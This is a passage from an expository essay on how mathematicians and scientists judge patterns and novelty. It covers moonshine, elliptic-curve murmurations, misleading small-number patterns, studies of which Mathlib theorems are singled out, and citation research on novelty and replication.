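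Conway and Simon Norton published a precise conjecture in 1979. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman then built an algebraic structure whose symmetries are the Monster and whose dimensions are the coefficients of *j*, apart from the 744. Richard Borcherds used it to prove the conjecture in 1992. But in *Monstrous Moonshine*, about 25 years after McKay's observation, Gannon thought many would say that mathematicians still hadn't grasped the essence of the matter. According to *An Overview of Penumbral Moonshine* (2021), the most mysterious part is still the special character of the functions Conway recognised.

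Moonshine might have started earlier. In 1975 Andrew Ogg noticed that the 15 primes that divide the size of the Monster were the same ones that had just turned up in his work on related functions. He offered a bottle of whiskey for an explanation.

### Murmurations

A more recent pattern came from data on elliptic curves, which have equations such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*. Number theorists want to know how many solutions a curve has in fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many, but no known method is certain to find the rank of every curve.

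Solutions are much easier to count if we care only about remainders. For the curve above, 16 pairs (*x*, *y*) give both sides the same remainder when we divide by 11. A typical curve has about 11 such pairs, so we record the difference, *a*₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5. We can compute a similar number, *a*ₚ, for every prime *p*. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, so their values of *a*ₚ should tend to be more negative.

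In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov reported what happens when we average *a*ₚ over many similar curves. They grouped curves by rank and by conductor, a number that measures a curve's complexity. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give averages for conductors from 200 to 400. Four of the primes are enough to show the pattern:

| Prime | Average *a*ₚ, even rank | Average *a*ₚ, odd rank |
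|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

At *p* = 13, the odd-rank curves have more solutions on average, as expected. At 53 they have fewer, and by 97 they have more again. Plotted against *p*, the two averages form waves that reminded Oliver of flocks of starlings, or murmurations.

Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) describes how the team found the murmurations. A machine-learning program had become very good at predicting ranks, and Lee asked Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, to work out why. Pozdnyakov averaged the curves in one range of conductors and plotted the result. The database happened to list curves by conductor, and most other orders would have hidden the waves. Experts also usually rescale *a*ₚ, which would have made the waves smaller, but Pozdnyakov didn't know to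 do this. Pozdnyakov was at first just pleased to have finished the assignment, but Lee, who knew what to expect, recognised that the plot was surprising.

According to He and colleagues, experts have remarked that the pattern could have been spotted in data from the 1950s. Anyone who drew the right graph could therefore have found it decades earlier.

There were good reasons not to dismiss the pattern as luck. The waves kept their shape across separate ranges of conductors, which had no curves in common, and their peaks lined up once the graphs were rescaled. Andrew Sutherland then checked more than a billion curves and found the same shape. He also found murmurations in other families of objects.

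Proofs came first for those other families. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Will Sawin and Sutherland explain that mathematicians have formulas for averages over such families but lack them for elliptic curves. They sorted elliptic curves by the size of the numbers in their equations instead of by conductor, and proved a partial result. In *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), Kumar proved that a related formula still holds when the average covers a much narrower range. The original pattern still has no complete proof, but it has led to theorems about several other kinds of object.

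### The strong law of small numbers

Many patterns that look just as convincing are false. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle. With one, two, three, four and five points, the circle is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but with six points it is divided into 31, not 32.

The correct formula is easy to derive. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. There is one line for each pair of points and one crossing for each set of four, so

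regions = 1 + (number of pairs) + (number of sets of four)

For six points this is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The formula happens to agree with doubling for up to five points, so those cases fit both.

Guy (1988) collected 35 misleading patterns of this sort and proposed a "strong law of small numbers": there aren't enough small numbers to meet all the demands on them. Thousands of different rules produce sequences that begin 1, 2, 4, so unrelated sequences often start the same way. MathWorld gives an example that lasts longer. Rounding up the powers of √*e*, starting with 1/√*e*, gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55, which are the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The next term is 91, but the next Fibonacci number is 89. Each power of √*e* is about 1.65 times the one before, while the ratio of successive Fibonacci numbers approaches 1.62, and rounding hides this difference at first.

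Even a very large number of cases may not be enough. A function called li(*x*), the integral of 1/ln *t* from 0 to *x*, gives an excellent estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. It seems always to be slightly too high:

| *x* | Primes up to *x* | li(*x*), rounded | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 |
| 10^9 | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 |
| 10^12 | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 |

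The estimate li(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x* has been too high at every large *x* where anyone has counted them, and the excess keeps growing. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate is too low infinitely often. Later calculations located a case near 1.4 × 10^316, far beyond any direct count. The primes fluctuate around a trend slightly below li(*x*), and the largest fluctuations grow relative to that gap roughly like ln ln ln *x*. This quantity is about 1.3 when *x* is 10^19 and only 1.9 at 10^316, so every number anyone has checked is small on this scale.

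### Telling coincidences from chance ones

The number of places someone looked matters as much for numbers as it did for the bump at 750 GeV. The value of *e*^π − π is 19.9991, which is within 0.0009 of a whole number. About one random number in 550 is that close, so anyone who tries several hundred simple expressions should expect to find one. By contrast, *e*^(π√163) falls short of a whole number by only 0.00000000000075. A random number would be that close about once in 670 billion tries, and nobody has tried that many expressions by hand. This coincidence does have an explanation, and it comes from the *j*-function:

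*e*^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/*e*^(π√163) + …

The first two terms on the right are whole numbers, and the third is the tiny shortfall, which contains the same 196,884 that McKay noticed.

A second test is whether the pattern holds in cases that played no part in finding it. Thompson's equations and Sutherland's curves passed this test, but the doubling of regions fails it at the sixth point. The test works best when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones, as when Conway compared a different part of the Monster's table with functions in an old book. Checking li(*x*) at another billion values mostly repeats the same observation.

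Neither test replaces a reason for the pattern. The Prime Pages' entry *law of small numbers* advises looking for a proof, or at least a rough argument, before making a conjecture. Even partial knowledge can help. If we know only that the number of regions follows a polynomial of degree 4, the misleading values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 determine that polynomial, and it correctly gives 31 for six points. Zeilberger (2016), in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law*, warns against overstating the lesson of Guy's examples.

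A pattern can be worth pursuing even if it has exceptions. Littlewood's theorem came from taking one such pattern seriously. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed another, that odd primes seem to leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1 when divided by 4. The primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861, and next at 616,841 (He et al.). The lead changes infinitely often, but the primes with remainder 3 are ahead most of the time, and explaining this has taught number theorists a lot about how primes are distributed.

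As with anomalies in science, a few famous cases can't show how often such leads succeed. Most contradictions mathematicians run into come from slips in their own algebra, which they correct without telling anyone. Nobody recorded the near matches between numbers that people noticed in 1978 and rightly ignored. Guy's 35 examples aren't a fair sample, because he chose them for being unusually deceptive. Siemion Fajtlowicz's running list of conjectures by the program Graffiti comes closer, since he circulated them before anyone knew which were true. But they all came from one program, which had already filtered them.

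## Large records of what researchers chose and valued

Libraries of theorems and databases of papers contain ordinary results as well as famous ones, though very little about work that nobody finished.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff studied 237,115 theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean. Most are minor, but Mathlib's contributors single out some of them in three ways:

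- They mark the main results of a file in the notes at the top of it (3,205 theorems).
- They link theorems to lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- They give theorems names, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

No two of these groups share more than about 10 per cent of their combined members.

Gangloff described each theorem by measurable features. Some concern the statement, such as its length and how much it differs from earlier statements. Others concern the proof, such as its length and the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. These can all be measured as soon as someone has proved the theorem. A separate group of features measures how much later proofs use the theorem. Gangloff trained a statistical model to weight each feature, then tested it on files left out of the training.

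We score the model on pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one marked and one unmarked. The score is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the marked theorem higher, known as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

| What ranked the theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use | 58% | 63% | 63% |
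| Proof length divided by statement length | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Features of the statement only | 67% | 80% | 79% |
| A language model shown the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Those features and the language model together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Adding a theorem's later use to the features known when it was proved changed these figures by at most 0.3 percentage points, so people seem to single out theorems for qualities visible before anyone has used them. Marked theorems tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements, and to rest on many layers of earlier work from several subfields. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions, so algebraists and probabilists seem to value much the same features, at least among those Gangloff measured.

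Only about one theorem in 74 is marked, so a figure of 78 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the top tenth of the ranking would include about two-fifths of the marked theorems, but only about one in 18 theorems there would be marked. Someone looking for main results would save a lot of time by starting with the top tenth, but would still have to read many minor lemmas.

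### New statements in familiar words

Other things being equal, a theorem scored higher if its statement was novel (unlike earlier ones in the library), but lower if its wording had high surprisal (a low probability under a general language model).

Both can hold because Gangloff measured novelty against the most similar earlier statement in Mathlib, and surprisal against everything the language model had learned from its training text. In a library with only basic facts about divisibility, "there are infinitely many primes" would be quite new, but its wording is ordinary. A lemma with seven awkward conditions may have very improbable wording and still be almost a copy of the lemma before it.

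Neither feature was much use by itself for finding marked theorems. A marked theorem was more novel than an unmarked one in 55 per cent of pairs, and its wording was more surprising in 49 per cent. Surprisal had a much stronger effect for named theorems, whose wording was less surprising than that of other theorems in about 70 per cent of pairs. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the model, but famous theorems appear in many textbooks, so their fame may partly explain why their wording was less surprising.

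This kind of surprisal also has little to do with whether mathematicians expected a theorem to be true. Littlewood's theorem that li(*x*) sometimes underestimates the number of primes up to *x* went against the pattern in every count, but it can be stated in ordinary notation. The finding about surprisal is therefore not evidence that mathematicians dislike unexpected theorems.

### Definitions and close variants

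Definitions were much harder to judge in advance. Mathlib's notes mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. When a marked definition was paired with an unmarked one, ranking them by later use put the marked one first in 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 61 per cent for features available at the start and 55 per cent for the language model. Gangloff also tried to predict the future use of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024, but once the forecast included each definition's existing use, the other features did not improve it. Programs such as FERMAT face this difficulty whenever they have to choose between new concepts before proving anything with them.

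The features also failed to pick out the right version of a theorem. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote similar statements, and Gangloff kept those that an automatic prover could prove. If the original theorem were that the angles of any triangle in a plane add up to 180 degrees, one variant might cover only right-angled triangles and another might give only an upper limit of 200 degrees. Both variants are true, but neither would replace the original in a textbook.

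With trivial variants removed, the method picked the real theorem from its group 62 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a random choice. This success came from a feature that measured how well each statement fitted the text just before it in the file. Contributors had written that text to lead up to the real theorem, so the feature revealed which statement was real. Without this feature, and with the trivial variants put back, the method picked the real theorem in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice. Even this small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff trained the method without any special cases and then tested it on them, it chose the real theorem only 16 per cent of the time.

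### From a library to research papers

Gangloff repeated the study on 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, comparing the theorems stated in each paper's introduction with its other results. Ranking by features of the statement put the introduction's theorems higher in only 53 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. Ranking by features of the proof did so in 63 per cent, and a language model shown only the statement did so in 67 per cent. This was a harder test, because most of the other results were also important enough for the authors to state formally, and because informal proofs often don't list everything they depend on.

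Someone choosing which conjecture to work on can judge only its statement, because there is no proof yet. The study therefore provides better evidence about which finished theorems to keep than about which conjectures to pursue. It also doesn't cover conjectures that mathematicians tried to prove and abandoned, so it can't show whether following any of these features would have saved them time.

Singling out a theorem is also an imperfect measure of its worth. Gangloff points out that a theorem can be named or cited because its author is famous, that theorems are usually named after whoever proved them first, and that teachers may choose a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. A valuable lemma in a little-read paper may get no recognition. Mathlib consists mostly of undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics. Still, mathematicians made these choices in the course of their work,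 which is an advantage over asking them to rate a few problems in a survey.

### Unusual combinations in conventional papers

Studies of science as a whole usually measure novelty by the combinations of earlier work that a paper cites. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers from every scientific field. They paired the journals in each paper's reference list and compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* more often than chance, but together with *Life Sciences* less often.

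Each paper then received two scores, one for conventionality, based on its typical pair, and one for novelty, based on its more unusual pairs. A hit was a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations over eight years.

| Papers from 1990 to 2000 | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Highly conventional, with some unusual pairs | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional, without unusual pairs | 5.82 |
| Less conventional, with some unusual pairs | 5.33 |
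| Less conventional, without unusual pairs | 2.05 |

Uzzi and colleagues concluded that the most successful papers add a little novelty to a very conventional base, but their figures don't suggest that the advantage of either quality depends on the other. Papers with unusual pairs of references had about 3.3 more hits per 100 than papers without them, whether or not the rest of their references were highly conventional. Papers with highly conventional references had about 3.8 more hits per 100 than other papers, with or without unusual pairs. Even among papers with both qualities, about 91 in 100 were not hits.

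References are an indirect measure of a paper's novelty. A novel proof may cite only familiar journals, and *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) questions whether a paper's references reflect its creativity at all. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) separates novelty of theory, method and results, which may have different effects when combined. It also notes that some researchers have found that moderate novelty attracts the most attention, much as Berlyne thought people prefer moderate surprise.

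The best amount of novelty may depend on the kind of success. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) reports that papers were most likely to disrupt their field when their references were highly unusual throughout. But *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) found that papers with unusual references tend to extend a dominant idea to distant topics. It analysed 54,612 papers with at least 500 citations each, and compared the topic of each paper's most-cited reference with the topics of its other references. On a map of topics, the angle between them was only 4.6 degrees wider for the most unusual papers than for the least unusual. Every paper in the sample was already a success, so this comparison can't show how often unusual papers succeed.

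### Novel papers take longer to succeed

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a stricter measure in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together and giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Of 661,643 papers published in 2001, 89 per cent had no new pairs. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent for its field, and compared these papers over 15 years with similar papers that had no new pairs.

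Highly novel papers received about 16 per cent more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more. Their odds of being in the top 10 per cent for citations were 18 per cent higher, and their odds of being in the bottom 10 per cent were 15 per cent higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1 per cent were 57 per cent higher, so if an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of getting there, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6 per cent.

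In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent, and they gained a clear advantage only from the fourth year. That advantage came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being among the most cited were 95 per cent higher. Within their own fields they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. They also appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of average citations) about 17 per cent lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

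One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a device for slicing tissue inside an electron microscope. The microscope could photograph each layer before the device shaved it off, which let researchers trace connections between brain cells. The paper did not enter the top 1 per cent for citations in biology until 2012. A funder judging it by citations after two or three years would have greatly underestimated it.

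Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. They did this to exclude trivial combinations, and they also tested other versions of the measure. But the rule uses information that nobody had when the paper came out, and it leaves out new combinations that weren't reused in that time. The measure may therefore overstate the reward a researcher can expect from trying a new combination.

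### Surprising combinations

A new combination may still be easy to predict. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that predicts the combinations in the next year's papers. It rates a combination as more likely when its subjects are popular and close to each other.

They used this model to calculate surprisal separately for a paper's contents (its keywords) and its contexts (the journals it cites). The two were almost unrelated. For example, a 1990 paper by Stephen Altschul and colleagues, which became one of the most cited of all time, described a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. The mix of journals it cited was more surprising than that of 97 per cent of papers, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15 per cent.

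The main results come from about 10 million biomedical papers. A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 10 per cent for citations in its year.

| Papers with the most surprising | Chance of a hit, compared with a random paper |
|---|---|
| Keywords | About 2 times |
| Cited journals | About 4 times |
| Keywords and cited journals | About 5 times |

Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways were hits. The pattern was similar in physics. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely as a random patent to be hits. The most successful papers often came from what Shi and Evans call expeditions, in which researchers from one field publish a solution for readers in a distant one. The most unusual expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to produce a hit.

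Wang and colleagues found much smaller effects than these, but they adjusted for a paper's field, number of references and number of authors, all of which can affect citations, and used a narrower definition of success. Both studies found that work that crossed fields did especially well.

Papers that won Nobel prizes in physiology or medicine had surprising keywords, but the mix of journals they cited was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees belong to particular disciplines and undervalue work that crosses between them. Citations may also overvalue such work, because more people could cite a paper that is relevant to several fields. The data don't show whether prizes or citations are the better measure of scientific worth.

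### Surprising findings and replication

Citations don't show whether a finding is true. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the replications, whose effects were half as large on average. More surprising findings tended to replicate less often, and the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the characteristics of the research teams did.

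We should expect surprising findings to fail more often, because evidence strong enough to confirm a plausible effect may leave an unlikely one in doubt, as happened with the bump at 750 GeV. Journals that prefer surprising results will therefore publish more false ones unless they also require stronger evidence.

False findings can attract much attention. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap remained after the replication results were published, and only 12 per cent of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

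Experts had bet on which studies would replicate, and the papers they expected to fail also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They say they could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers or on how interesting reviewers found each paper.

Other studies disagree about how citations relate to replication:

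- For psychology alone, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the citation gap was small and not statistically significant.
- *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations do not predict replicability either way.
- In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 received about 30 per cent more citations than others. However, getting the same output from a published model is different from repeating an experiment on new people.
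- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers and found that citations fell by an average of 14 per cent after a failed replication.

The evidence therefore shows that a high citation count is a poor reason to believe a result, though it doesn't support a general rule that false findings get more citations. A discredited paper whose citations fell by 14 per cent would still keep most of them. Many highly cited results have never had a proper test, and *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of 89 studies.

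### Why citation is not truth

Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides believing them, such as needing a method, a contrast or an example of a mistake. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that authors mainly choose citations that help persuade readers of the value of their own work. Citation counts also depend on a field's size and who works in it, and *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that these counts do not fully capture originality or usefulness in medicine and technology.

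A false finding can be worth pursuing if testing it teaches people something, so citations to it are not always wasted. But a citation count is the same whether ten groups learned from testing the finding or built on it without checking it. In pure mathematics, a proof checker can remove most doubts about whether a theorem is true, but a correct theorem may still receive attention because of fashion or its author's reputation.

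### Would seeking novelty pay?

Even if citations measured worth perfectly, these studies would not show that researchers should seek novelty. Nearly all the papers in them had already passed peer review. Suppose researchers begin 1,000 surprising projects and 1,000 ordinary ones, with these results:

| | Surprising projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Published | 80 | 500 |
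| Hits | 20 | 50 |
| Hits per 100 published papers | 25 | 10 |
| Hits per 100 projects started | 2 | 5 |

In this invented example, someone who looked only at published papers would conclude that surprise makes a hit two and a half times as likely, when it actually makes a hit less than half as likely. There is some evidence that novel work does face a stricter filter. Wang and colleagues cite research in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel grant proposals. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how sceptically peer reviewers treat surprising work.

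Other differences between researchers could produce the link. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, papers by three or more authors included unusual pairs about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for single authors. Larger teams also had more hits at almost every level of novelty. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of authors, but not for ability or resources. If skilled, well-funded researchers are better at combining distant ideas successfully, someone without those advantages might do worse by copying them.

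Following the measure directly would be even less useful, because an author can easily make a paper's references more unusual by citing a journal from an unrelated field, without improving the research.

As with anomalies, a better test would follow every project from its start, including those that researchers abandon, and would ideally assign people at random to unusual or conventional projects. Si, Hashimoto and Yang's experiment with randomly assigned ideas came close, but it compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model rather than novel ideas with conventional ones.
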